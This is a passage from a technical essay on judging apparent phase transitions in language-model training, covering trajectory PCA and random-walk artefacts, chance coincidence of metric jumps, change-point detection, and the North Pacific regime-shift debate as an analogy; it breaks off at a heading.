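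Suppose that after "yo" the model assigns "u" a probability of 0.28 and a wrong letter 0.30. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable letter, never produces "you" in this context. If the probability of "u" rises to 0.32 and the wrong letter stays at 0.30, greedy decoding always produces "you". With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the share of correct continuations would rise only from 28% to 32%. If many correct letters become the most probable at about the same stage of training, p can jump even though the probabilities change gradually.

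The smooth loss curve fits this explanation. A jump on one token in a thousand can be too small to see in the average loss, but this change affected a large share of all words, and so most of the characters. If their probabilities had improved suddenly, the loss should have dropped visibly. This isn't conclusive, because the loss is measured on real text, while each generated character also depends on the model's earlier mistakes.

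Greedy decoding also undermines the assumption that words are independent. The previous 128 characters determine the next one, so once the same 128 characters recur, the text repeats forever. Farid reports that the Pythia models and OpenAI's GPT-2 write coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, and fall into repetition below it. If the Shakespeare model did the same, many of the 21-word windows would be near copies of each other, and the 30,000 characters would contain much less evidence than the same amount of varied text. The identity between the two variances would still hold, but the values 1 − p and p would no longer be correct.

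The decoding may not have been purely greedy. An untrained model that always picks its most probable character would probably soon repeat itself, but Hong and Hong found correct words scattered almost at random at step 0, which looks more like random sampling. They acknowledge that other decoding methods might shift the transition, though they expect it to persist. Repeating the analysis at several temperatures, or measuring the probability of whole words without generating text, would test whether it does.

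### Choosing metrics that overlap less

No choice of metrics can remove the shared weights, but researchers can reduce the other overlaps:

1. Write out how each metric follows from the raw probabilities, activations, attention weights or network weights. If one metric follows from another, count only one of them.
2. Calculate all the metrics on invented data in which a single quantity improves steadily. If some of them bend together, treat them as one.
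3. Use different texts for each metric. If only one collection is available, split it at random.
4. Choose metrics from different parts of the calculation. One could come from attention on artificial sequences and another from output probabilities on natural text. The two syntax scores in the BERT study come close to this.
5. Score probabilities instead of generated text where possible. Otherwise, generate the text at several temperatures and check that the onset stays in the same place.
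6. Choose a rule for onsets in advance and apply it to each metric separately, instead of taking the window from one metric as in the induction head study.
7. Check how the metrics behave in quiet parts of training. If their changes from one checkpoint to the next are strongly correlated there, a joint jump is worth little more than a single one. A low correlation is only partly reassuring, because the metrics' gradients may become more alike during the jump.
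8. Include a metric that the proposed change should not affect. For induction heads, this could be the loss on words that appear for the first time in a text and don't follow a repeated phrase. If this loss falls just as sharply, the cause is probably something broader than learning to copy.

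## What principal components of a training trajectory show

One metric in the induction head study was the path of per-token losses, which turned abruptly while induction heads were forming. Researchers draw such paths with trajectory PCA, which reduces the thousands of losses or outputs from each checkpoint to two or three numbers. The method is attractive because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But the second component of almost any smooth series turns somewhere, even if the series is random, so a sharp turn does not by itself show that a network has started to learn something different.

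### From checkpoints to a path

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of tokens or inputs.
2. At every checkpoint, record the loss on each token, or each output, as one vector.
3. Stack the vectors into a matrix with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each token.
4. Centre the matrix by subtracting each column's average from its entries.
5. Find the direction in which the rows vary most. This is the first component. The second is the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most.
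6. Plot each checkpoint's scores on the two components and join the points in order of training.

A component is a list of weights, one for each token. A checkpoint's score is the sum of its centred losses, each multiplied by that token's weight. In the invented run below, a model learns three tokens one after another, and the loss on each falls from 3 nats to 1.

| Checkpoint | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | First score | Second score |
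|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.71 | 0.71 |

The column averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so the centred losses at checkpoint 1 are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The first component has weights of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50. It follows the general fall in loss and accounts for 68% of the variance. The second has weights of 0.71, 0 and −0.71 and accounts for 20%. Its score at checkpoint 1 is 0.71 × 1.5 − 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.71.

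On the plot, the path moves steadily left while it drops, levels off and climbs again. It turns in the middle of the run, although the model learns one more token in every interval.

### What a turn means

Between two checkpoints, the second score changes by

0.71 × (change in loss on A) − 0.71 × (change in loss on C).

The path turns when this sum changes sign, which happens here because the model has finished learning A and moves on to C. The path can turn without any loss rising or one mechanism replacing another. With thousands of tokens, a turn still means only that progress on the tokens with positive weights has fallen behind progress on those with negative weights, or the reverse. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, so a dip and a peak mean the same thing.

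In a single training run, the score on the second principal component nearly always has to reverse direction. PCA makes the scores on different components uncorrelated across checkpoints, and two series that each move in only one direction are always correlated, positively or negatively. So if the first score falls throughout training, as it does in most plots, the second must reverse at least once. This happens whether or not the network reorganized, so a reversal alone is not evidence for or against reorganization. Only its position, its sharpness and the tokens that contribute to it can be informative.

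A network can reorganize without its training trajectory turning. If its outputs switch from one solution to another between two checkpoints, the trajectory makes a long jump, which may lie mostly along the first component and look like a straight stretch. A corner appears only if the trajectory then continues in a new direction.

### How the set-up changes the plot

The choice of tokens can change where the path turns. Without token A, the second scores in the example become −0.22, −0.22, 1.01 and −0.57, so the path turns at checkpoint 3 instead of halfway between checkpoints 2 and 3.

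Checkpoint spacing matters because PCA weights every checkpoint equally. Suppose the researcher had saved ten copies of the model before it learned A, instead of one. The scores on the second component would be 0.08 for all ten copies and then −1.14, −0.54 and 0.92, and the turn would move to checkpoint 2. Carroll and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in real runs. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and added others on a logarithmic scale, which puts many early in training. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave much the same plots as the full set, but the evenly spaced checkpoints alone gave noticeably different curves.

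A few erratic inputs can also dominate the components. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, recorded the log probability that Pythia models gave to each of 10,000 texts. They removed the 300 texts with the largest jumps between checkpoints. The text with the largest jump was a string of repeated symbols. They also dropped the one-billion-parameter model's checkpoint at step 116,000 because its weights were abnormally far from those of the checkpoints just before and after it. They suspect that the file was not saved properly. A damaged file could make many metrics jump at once.

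Researchers often pool several runs in one PCA to compare their paths on the same axes. Kishino and colleagues did this for five sizes of Pythia, and the paths nearly overlapped on the leading components. But any two of the finished models still diverged by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte of text, compared with about 0.01 to 0.05 between neighbouring checkpoints late in training. The differences between sizes showed up in lower components, which a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

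Pooling runs also means that the second component doesn't have to turn in every run. The scores only have to be uncorrelated over the whole pool, so one run's path can be straight while another's bends. This makes pooled plots more informative if the runs differ in a way the researcher understands.

### Why a random walk turns halfway

The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 workshop paper that applied PCA to the weights of networks during training. The analysis showed oscillations that were hard to explain, including Lissajous curves, the paths of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each oscillate at their own frequency. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that PCA of a random walk produces the same curves.

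In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t).

The steps are independent and average zero. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost at right angles. If each step also has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is approximately |s − t|. The invented run above has exactly this form, since each step changes a different token by the same amount.

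The scores depend only on these distances. Let G be the matrix of dot products between the centred positions. The scores on each component form a series c(t) that G merely multiplies by a constant λ, and λ is proportional to the variance that the component explains. Because |s − t| is a straight line in t except for a kink at t = s, the inverse of G has a simple effect on any series that averages zero. Apart from corrections at the two ends, it turns c(t) into

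2c(t) − c(t − 1) − c(t + 1).

For c(t) = cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps, the two neighbours add up to 2cos(πk/n) × c(t). The inverse therefore multiplies the cosine by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)), and G multiplies it by

λₖ = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

Component k therefore follows cos(πkt/n). Its variance in a long walk is proportional to 1/k², and the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so its share of the total variance is 6/(π²k²).

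| Component | Course over the run | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a wave | 60.8% |
| 2 | One wave | 15.2% |
| 3 | One and a half waves | 6.8% |
| 4 | Two waves | 3.8% |

The first two principal components of a high-dimensional random walk together explain 76% of its variance. A plot that captures three quarters of a training run's movement therefore does not by itself show that the run has simple structure.

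The shape of the plot follows from the identity cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The height of each wave is proportional to 1/k. If the first component is x = a cos(πt/n), the second is y = (a/2) cos(2πt/n), so

y = x²/a − a/2.

This is a parabola with its lowest point at x = 0, which the walk reaches halfway through, at t = n/2. The steps just before and after this point come from the same distribution as all the others, so the low point does not mark a change in the process that generates the walk.

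Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula closely. The effect doesn't require so many dimensions. In the blog post *The purposeful drunkard*, a walk of 250 points in 25 dimensions seems to take a directed path from one side of the plot to the other.

### How closely training resembles a random walk

The gradient pushes the weights in directions that reduce the loss, so training is not a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore compared their formula with the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. The shares of variance resembled those of a random walk with steady drift. Plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger.

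They also studied a walk in which a force proportional to the distance pulls each position back towards a minimum. If the pull removes a fraction α of the distance at every step, the walk behaves like a free one for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or roughly 50 if α is 0.01. After that it wanders at a nearly constant distance from the minimum, and the variance spreads more evenly over the components. In their experiments, a linear image classifier came to resemble this walk later in training.

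Over a whole run, the paths of both networks looked like random walks with shrinking steps. If the steps change length gradually, the calculation above puts the turn about halfway along the path, measured by adding up the distances between successive checkpoints. When the steps shrink, the path reaches that point before the run is half over. If they shrink at a constant rate to a tenth of their original length, the turn comes about a quarter of the way through the run. Such a walk should therefore turn early in training, while the loss is falling fast. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the transition came between 10% and 30% of the way through training, so the position of the turn doesn't by itself rule out a random walk.

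### The same effect in other time series

Like random walks, smooth signals and time-shifted copies of a single signal produce components that oscillate, as Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording compare the effect to a filter that keeps only slow changes. Many different signals have similar slow changes, so very different data can produce the same components. In economics, Gonzalo and Pitarakis warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (2020) that applying PCA to series in which each value depends heavily on the one before can produce false relationships.

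Time-shifted signals are especially relevant to per-token losses. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of brain cells that all respond with the same curve at slightly different times. For tokens, let the loss on token i be aᵢL(t + τᵢ), where L is a shared learning curve, aᵢ its size for that token and τᵢ a small shift in time. Then

aᵢL(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢL(t) + aᵢτᵢL′(t).

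The first component follows L and the second follows its slope, L′. If L is a single S-shaped fall, L′ is largest in magnitude where the loss falls fastest, so the second component turns at that point. The path would then turn at the same time as the average loss drops steeply, even if the model learned only one thing, a little earlier on some tokens than on others. The coincidence is therefore weak evidence that two separate aspects of the network changed.

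A commenter on "The purposeful drunkard" argues that when a network develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far that development has progressed, and the second tends to turn near the midpoint of development, even if this is far from the middle of the run in steps. The commenter had only partly proved this. If the argument is right, a turn can help locate stages in a run that has them, but it cannot show that the stages exist, because a random walk also turns at its midpoint.

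### A turn that agrees with another metric

Carroll and colleagues knew about this objection when they studied transformers that infer hidden linear rules from examples. They ran one joint PCA on the functional outputs of 24 runs that started from the same initial weights. Each run had a different number of rules in its training list, and one had no limit. The 512 test sequences all came from a single rule that was on every finite list.

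The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance, so nearly three quarters of it lay outside the plot. Because the runs were pooled, the 27.5% should be compared with a pool of random walks rather than with the 76% from a single walk. For 24 independent walks of equal length from one starting point, the same kind of calculation gives only about 7%. The leading components of such a pool would mostly separate the walks from each other, and the individual paths would not turn along them. The real runs must therefore have shared much more of their movement than independent walks would, and only shared movement can produce the artificial parabola in a pooled plot.

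The researchers interpreted the first component as development time because each run's score on it closely followed the run's loss on sequences from the familiar rule. The scores and the loss both come from predictions for that rule, so their agreement is not independent evidence for this interpretation.

They interpret the second component as the difference between the two methods the models could use, ridge regression and averaging the listed rules. To check this, they calculated the ideal predictions of each method and added them to the plot after fitting the components, so these predictions did not influence the axes. With between 16 and 128 rules, the paths bent towards ridge regression before turning towards averaging. Predictions made after only a few examples, where the two methods differ most, also had the largest weights in the second component.

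Carroll and colleagues write that a turn like this is not necessarily meaningful and should have support from independent information. They accept this one only because the out-of-distribution loss, the loss on sequences from new rules, reached its minimum at the same time.

The out-of-distribution loss is computed on other sequences and without PCA, so neither the random-walk effect nor the choice of checkpoints can make it fall and then rise. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 in the run with 16 rules, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128, and the turns in the second component followed these minima. A match across several runs is much harder to explain by chance than a match in one. However, the researchers judged the match from plots of smoothed curves and did not calculate how closely the two sets of times agreed.

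In another respect, the two metrics measure nearly the same thing. Ridge regression is the best possible method for new rules in this experiment, so the out-of-distribution loss is lowest when a model's predictions are closest to it. If the second component also measures closeness to ridge regression, both metrics should change direction at the same time. Their agreement is good evidence that the researchers interpreted the component correctly, but it adds little evidence that a model changed its method. That evidence comes mainly from the rise in out-of-distribution loss. The PCA also shows that predictions for a familiar rule changed direction at about the same time.

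Carroll and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of the two ideal methods, using the full output vectors instead of the plot. This is a better test than looking for a turn in the plotted path when researchers know the candidate solutions in advance, because a path can pass close to a point on a flat plot while remaining far from it in the other dimensions. Neither test rules out an influence from the training schedule, since the learning rate was still rising at all these minima.

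### Controls for trajectory PCA

One control is to run the same PCA on simulated random walks. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, the researcher measures the distance between their vectors and takes a step of that length in a random direction, then adds up the steps. Repeating this many times gives a range for the position and sharpness of the turn and for the share of variance in each component. Only results outside these ranges need further explanation.

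In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) used such walks on a different kind of path. They kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a text from it, then repeatedly lengthened the text by one token and adjusted the vector again. They counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in the vector's path.

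| Model | Actual path | Random walk with the same step lengths |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8 | 51.3 |

The random walk needed only slightly more than thirteen components, even though the vector has hundreds of entries. Most of the apparent simplicity in the three smaller models is therefore what any random walk would show. The largest model's path needed more components than the random walk, so it had some structure of its own.

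A simulated walk for losses or outputs should include a pull that keeps it from spreading too fast, at least late in training. Kishino and colleagues found that between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of Pythia's training, the squared distance the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to time, as in a random walk. For the log probabilities of texts, the squared distance grew only as time to the power 0.15 to 0.33. With a power of 0.2, the squared distance after ten intervals is only about 1.6 times that after one, whereas in a random walk it would be ten times.

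Another control shuffles the order of the real steps, which leaves the start, the end and the set of movements unchanged. If the shuffled path turns like the real one, the order in which the network learned things did not affect the shape. Tarasov and colleagues used shuffling to test whether large jumps came in clusters. For the 8-billion-weight model, the correlation between the sizes of successive jumps was 0.44, compared with 0 after shuffling. For the smallest model, it was 0 even before shuffling. They also compared the paths with a perfectly smooth curve. Every model's path differed greatly from it, so that comparison alone would have made all the models seem to leap between separate regions.

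A commenter on "The purposeful drunkard" suggests a permutation test that breaks up the correlations in the data. Such a test has to shuffle the steps between checkpoints, not the checkpoints themselves, because reordering the checkpoints would not change the components. Shuffling each token's losses separately would destroy the smoothness of the series, so both real training and a random walk would look significant.

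Repeating the PCA on held-out tokens can show that a handful of odd tokens did not cause the turn, but it cannot rule out a random walk. If the losses behaved like a random walk, each half of the tokens would also form one, and both halves would turn at the same point. A better check is to use the component's weights to identify which kinds of token it separates, such as repeated and unrepeated words, and then plot the difference in average loss between those two kinds on new text. This check is better because nothing forces that difference to turn.

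Another useful test is to fit the components to one run and project a second run, trained from a different seed, onto them. If the runs were independent random walks, the second path would stay nearly flat, because two such walks in a high-dimensional space share almost no directions. If the second path turns in the same way as the first, both networks learned the same groups of tokens in the same order. The paths could also match without a reorganization if some tokens are easier to learn than others.

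The most direct control is a run that lacks the proposed transition, such as the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, whose paths did not turn abruptly. This run must be plotted on the same axes as the other runs, because in a separate PCA, its second component would nearly always turn too. If most of the pooled runs have the transition, the axes will mainly describe their movement, and a run without it may look straight only because the plot leaves out the directions in which it changes. Researchers can address this by including equal numbers of both kinds of run and reporting how much of each run's variance the plot captures.

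## How often jumps coincide by chance

Two metrics can jump in the same window of training even if they share no arithmetic, data or mechanism. This is unlikely if jumps are rare and spread over the whole run, but likely if they are common and crowded into one part of it. The smooth loss curves of large language models suggest that jumps are rare, but the losses on single tokens suggest that they are common.

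### Jumps on single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with language models of up to 6 billion weights, and followed the losses on individual tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed on a high plateau, fell within a limited stretch and then stayed on a lower plateau. They described each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

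ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

- τ is the learning time, when half of the fall has happened.
- Δ is the size of the fall. It is negative if the loss rises.
- λ is the sharpness. The middle 80% of the fall takes about 4.4/λ.
- ℓ_post is the loss on the final plateau.

For example, let τ be 10,000 steps, λ 0.002 per step, Δ 0.8 nats and ℓ_post 0.5 nats. The loss then falls from 1.22 to 0.58 nats between steps 8,900 and 11,100, and hardly changes before or after. t can also be the amount of training data or the model size, and Wang and colleagues fitted all three.

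They analyzed training steps most closely in a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. The times at which it learned individual tokens roughly followed a power law, with many learned early and fewer and fewer later. To test whether these times explain the smooth total loss, they shifted the same average curve to each token's learning time and added up the results. The sum closely matched the rate at which the real loss fell. The total loss is smooth because each token contributes so little to it.

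A sigmoid fit returns a learning time for any curve, and with a small λ the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the fit alone does not show that learning is sudden. The raw curves are better evidence, and so is an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They continued training from step 2,000, giving more weight to texts with many tokens that an earlier model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster, so the fitted times do contain information about when a model can learn a token.

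The same token also tended to be learned at a similar time in runs with different seeds, which limits what repeated runs can show about chance. If two unrelated tokens happen to be learned at 9,800 and 10,000 steps, their learning times will nearly coincide in one seed after another. Running more seeds therefore can't rule out that the researcher happened to compare two tokens with similar learning times.

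Learning times also depend on how hard a token is to predict. Models learned frequent tokens before rare ones, ordinary web text before code, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that need a long context. Two metrics measured on equally difficult text may therefore jump at about the same time, even if they depend on different mechanisms.

### Jumps along single directions

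The loss on one token can itself be a sum of several changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated them with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). It builds on the work of Lan and colleagues, who divided each change in the total loss among individual weights. POLCA instead divides the change in each token's loss among directions in weight space, each of which can involve many weights at once. The method has four steps:

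1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the average loss curves most strongly, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each token and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, multiply the slope of the token's loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved along it. A further term corrects for curvature.
3. Add up these products over training to get one curve for each token and direction, called the projected loss.
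4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along a direction in which a token's loss has a slope of −2, and 0.2 along another in which the slope is 0.5. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 nats and the second raises it by 0.1. The ordinary loss falls by only 0.1, which hides half of the first change.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer, but not whether the digits required a carry. The highest share of digits requiring a carry in any group was 51%, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. In 36% of the POLCA groups, the change began on average after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups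 based on ordinary losses changed that late.

They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss fell suddenly while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. Another direction separated appositives, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France", from similar phrases, such as items in a list. The projected loss of one of these two groups rose while that of the other fell.

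These results show that ordinary losses can hide changes in particular skills, but they are weaker evidence about how many separate jumps occur. The 36% figure depends on when each curve bends most sharply, not on how sharp the bend is, so it may include gradual changes. POLCA also forms groups separately for every direction, which gives it more chances to find a group with a high share of carries.

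Changes along a single direction coincide partly by construction. The weights move the same distance along it for every token, so a burst of movement bends many curves at the same step. The groups are therefore more informative about which tokens respond alike than about whether their changes coincide.

Splitting the loss more finely also gives researchers more curves to search. In the addition experiment, 5,000 output tokens and 50 directions gave 250,000 possible curves, before the researchers discarded those that did not fall. Anyone who searches this many curves for a jump near a particular step is likely to find one.

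### Counting the coincidences

Suppose a researcher saves ten checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 512,000. The checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with nine intervals between them. If two unrelated jumps are equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, they fall in the same interval one time in nine. Twenty metrics form 190 pairs, so about 21 pairs should coincide by chance.

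Larger coincidences are also common. With 20 onsets in nine intervals, at least three must fall in the same one, and there is about an even chance that some interval contains five or more. A researcher who plots 20 metrics and then reports the ones that match can therefore always report a triple coincidence. If the researcher names three metrics in advance, the probability that all three share an interval is only 1 in 81.

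Chance coincidences are more likely when jumps cluster in time. If a share pₖ of jumps falls in interval k, two unrelated jumps coincide with probability Σpₖ², and three with probability Σpₖ³.

| Jumps and checkpoints | Two named metrics coincide | Expected pairs out of 190 | Three named metrics coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both evenly spread in log time | 11% | 21 | 1% |
| Half the jumps in one early interval, the rest spread evenly over the other eight | 28% | 53 | 13% |
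| Jumps evenly spread in log time, checkpoints evenly spaced in steps | 44% | 84 | 28% |

The jumps are no more crowded in the last row than in the first row, but the first interval now runs from step 1,000 to about step 57,800 and contains 65% of the jumps.

The power law found by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how closely the jumps on single tokens cluster in time. Suppose the loss above its final value falls in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the training step, and each token contributes a fall of similar size and shape. The number of tokens learned per step then falls roughly as t^(−1−α), so each doubling of the step count contains 2^(−α) times as many learning times as the one before. If α is 0.1, this factor is 0.93, and two random tokens share one of the nine intervals 11.5% of the time, almost the same as if learning times were spread evenly across the intervals. If α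 is 0.5, they share an interval 19% of the time.

The metrics that researchers choose to plot probably jump closer together in time than the losses on random tokens do. For example, most of the probe scores for BERT and Pythia rose in one early period. For metrics like these, the second row of the table may be more accurate than the first.

More frequent checkpoints help only if the researcher also requires a closer match. Suppose onsets are evenly spread in log time between steps 100 and 100,000, and two onsets coincide if the later step number is at most 1.2 times the earlier one. This tolerance covers a fraction w = ln 1.2/ln 1,000 ≈ 0.026 of the range. Two unrelated onsets fall within it with probability 2w − w², or about 5%. With 20 metrics, about ten of the 190 pairs would still coincide by chance.

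### What change-point methods detect

All these calculations assume that each onset can be dated reliably. The break rule from the BERT study places the onset at the sharpest bend in a curve, but even a smooth curve has a sharpest bend. On the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the rule picks the point about 21% of the way up, if it compares points that are close together. It picks this point whether the rise takes a hundred steps or the whole run.

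The problem is even clearer with a loss that falls more and more slowly, without any jump. The curve never bends towards a faster fall, and it comes closest at the end, where it is almost straight, so the rule returns the last checkpoint it can score. Two such curves therefore appear to break at exactly the same time.

Change-point methods try to decide whether a series changed at all, as well as when. One of the oldest uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For a series x₁, …, x_N with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, it calculates

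C(k) = [(x₁ − x̄) + … + (xₖ − x̄)] / (s√N)

for every k. If the series is low at first and high later, this sum falls until the shift and then climbs back to zero. The method picks the k at which C(k) is furthest from zero, and reports a change only if that distance exceeds a threshold.

The threshold has to allow for the search over all k. *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* (Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2023), a review of these methods as used on climate data, gives a threshold of 1.358 for a 5% false-alarm rate in long series of independent values. If the researcher had named the halfway point in advance, a threshold of 0.98 would be enough. The review lists several published studies that used thresholds too low for a search.

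Penalized segmentation can find more than one change. It divides the series into segments and minimizes

(sum of squared deviations from each segment's mean) + (penalty × number of change points).

The penalty stops the method from adding a change point for every small fluctuation. But the method assumes that the mean is constant within a segment, so it can also split a steady climb into segments. For the values 0, 1, 2, …, 9, the squared deviations add up to 82.5 without a change point and to 20 with one in the middle. Any penalty below 62.5 therefore produces at least one change point in a straight line. Lund and colleagues warn that methods that search for a single shift can also find one in a steady trend, and tend to place it near the centre of the series.

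The researcher also has to choose how short a segment may be. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT, a penalized method, to a metric of how abruptly probe accuracy changes from layer to layer. The metric was measured at 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, most of them evenly spaced in log time. Each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints, and PELT placed a change at step 256. The minimum prevents the method from treating one or two unusual checkpoints as a separate phase, but it also rules out a change at the first or last few checkpoints.

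In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. At each checkpoint they measured the gap in log perplexity (the average per-token loss) between the two kinds of sentence. In nearly a third of the 67 tests, the model failed to favour the acceptable sentences consistently even late in training.

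Two methods, a form of CUSUM and a segmentation program called ruptures, often gave very different dates for when the gap opened on the same test.

| Test | Step according to CUSUM | Step according to ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands | 2,300 | 4,900 |
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Gender agreement of reflexive pronouns | 2,300 | 9,750 |
| Number agreement of reflexive pronouns | 20,000 | 4,900 |
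| Average of the nine tests where the gap changed from wrong to right | 20,367 | 6,994 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the form of CUSUM used. It picks the point with the largest difference between the mean before and the mean after, without adjusting for the number of checkpoints on each side. Near either end of the run, one of these means comes from only a few checkpoints, so a large difference can arise by chance. This form of CUSUM also has no threshold, so it gives a date for every test.

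The ruptures dates look more orderly. For the 44 tests that Manna and colleagues list with both dates, the ruptures dates all fall between steps 3,450 and 9,750 of a run of about 30,800 steps. The model may have acquired much of its grammar in one period, and the researchers place the main structural organization at around step 6,000. But they saved checkpoints more densely early in training, and their formulas treat the checkpoints as a simple sequence, whose middle comes well before the middle of the run. A method that places a change near the centre of any steady trend could therefore give similar early dates for many tests that have no jump. Running ruptures on simulated smooth curves at the same checkpoints would show how much of the agreement comes from the spacing.

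Change-point methods can also miss real changes. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three of them on training runs in which the information a network represented sometimes became harder to read. The researchers knew when each decline began and set the alarm thresholds on separate control runs. Even the best combinations of metric and method, chosen after the tests, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) in only 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

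### Regime shifts in the North Pacific

Another source of false change points is that neighbouring values in a series tend to be similar. A simple model of this is red noise:

x(t) = ρx(t − 1) + ε(t),

where x is the deviation from the long-term mean, ε is fresh random noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, a series that is far above its mean at one point will probably still be above it at the next few. Long stretches on one side of the mean can look like separate phases, although nothing about the process has changed. With ρ equal to 1, the series becomes a random walk, like those in the discussion of trajectory PCA.

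Lund and colleagues show how much the result depends on the test's assumptions, using annual temperatures in central England from 1900 to 2020. A test that treats the years as independent finds a shift in 1988 with a p-value below one in a million. If the test allows each year to depend on the one before, the p-value rises to 0.31 and the shift is no longer significant. If it also allows for a steady warming trend, the p-value is 0.04 and the 1988 shift is significant again.

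Marine scientists have argued about a case much like joint jumps in training. In *Empirical evidence for North Pacific regime shifts in 1977 and 1989*, Hare and Mantua (2000) collected 100 time series from 1965 to 1997, 31 on climate and 69 on marine life. They found the regime shift that earlier researchers had placed in 1977, and another in 1989 that affected only parts of the ecosystem. The 1989 shift was clearer in the biological series than in the climate series.

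Rudnick and Davis (2003), in *Red noise and regime shifts*, tested whether the composite method for identifying regime shifts could find them where there were none. They generated independent series of red noise with the same mix of slow and fast variation as an index of North Pacific sea temperature. These series had no shared event and no separate stable states, but the method was still likely to find regime shifts in them.

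Averaging many series can create a false shift if researchers first turn some of them upside down so that every series rises across the year of a suspected shift. Suppose the series are unrelated and the random differences between their earlier and later means have a standard deviation of 1. Flipping makes all the differences positive, so the average of 100 series will show a step of about 0.8. Without flipping, the step would usually be smaller than 0.2. The same thing can happen with training metrics if a researcher gives each one whatever sign makes it rise at a suspected transition.

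Rudnick and Davis had shown that the method gave too many false positives, but they had not shown that the regime shifts were false. They made this explicit in *Comment on 'Regime shifts and red noise in the North Pacific'* (2006) and left open whether true regimes exist.

In *The Problem of Red Noise in Climate Regime Shift Detection*, Rodionov tried to remove the red noise before looking for shifts, a procedure called prewhitening. It subtracts ρ times the previous value from each value, which leaves independent noise if the model is right. In simulated series of 100 points with ρ = 0.9, a detection method without prewhitening raised about one false alarm per series. With prewhitening, false alarms were rare, but the method found fewer of the real shifts because the subtraction shrinks a shift to 1 − ρ of its size.

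Rodionov then applied the procedure to the sea-temperature index for 1900 to 2005, with ρ estimated at 0.46. Shifts in 1948 and 1976 remained significant, but a possible third shift in 1999 disappeared. The first two would become insignificant only if ρ were at least 0.8, well above the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, 0.66. Some of the apparent shifts may therefore be more than red noise.

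Even this does not settle what caused them. In *North Pacific regime shifts*, Overland, Rodionov and colleagues (2008) describe three models that fit 104 years of the index about equally well. One switches between stable states, while the other two have only random disturbances with long-lasting effects. Telling the models apart would take several hundred years of data. Overland and colleagues also note that some researchers use "regime shift" for any lasting step in a series, while others reserve it for a change between distinct states of the underlying system. The term "phase transition" has the same ambiguity when researchers apply it to a jump in a training metric. However, they can repeat a training run and intervene in it, which they cannot do with an ocean.

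### A test fixed in advance

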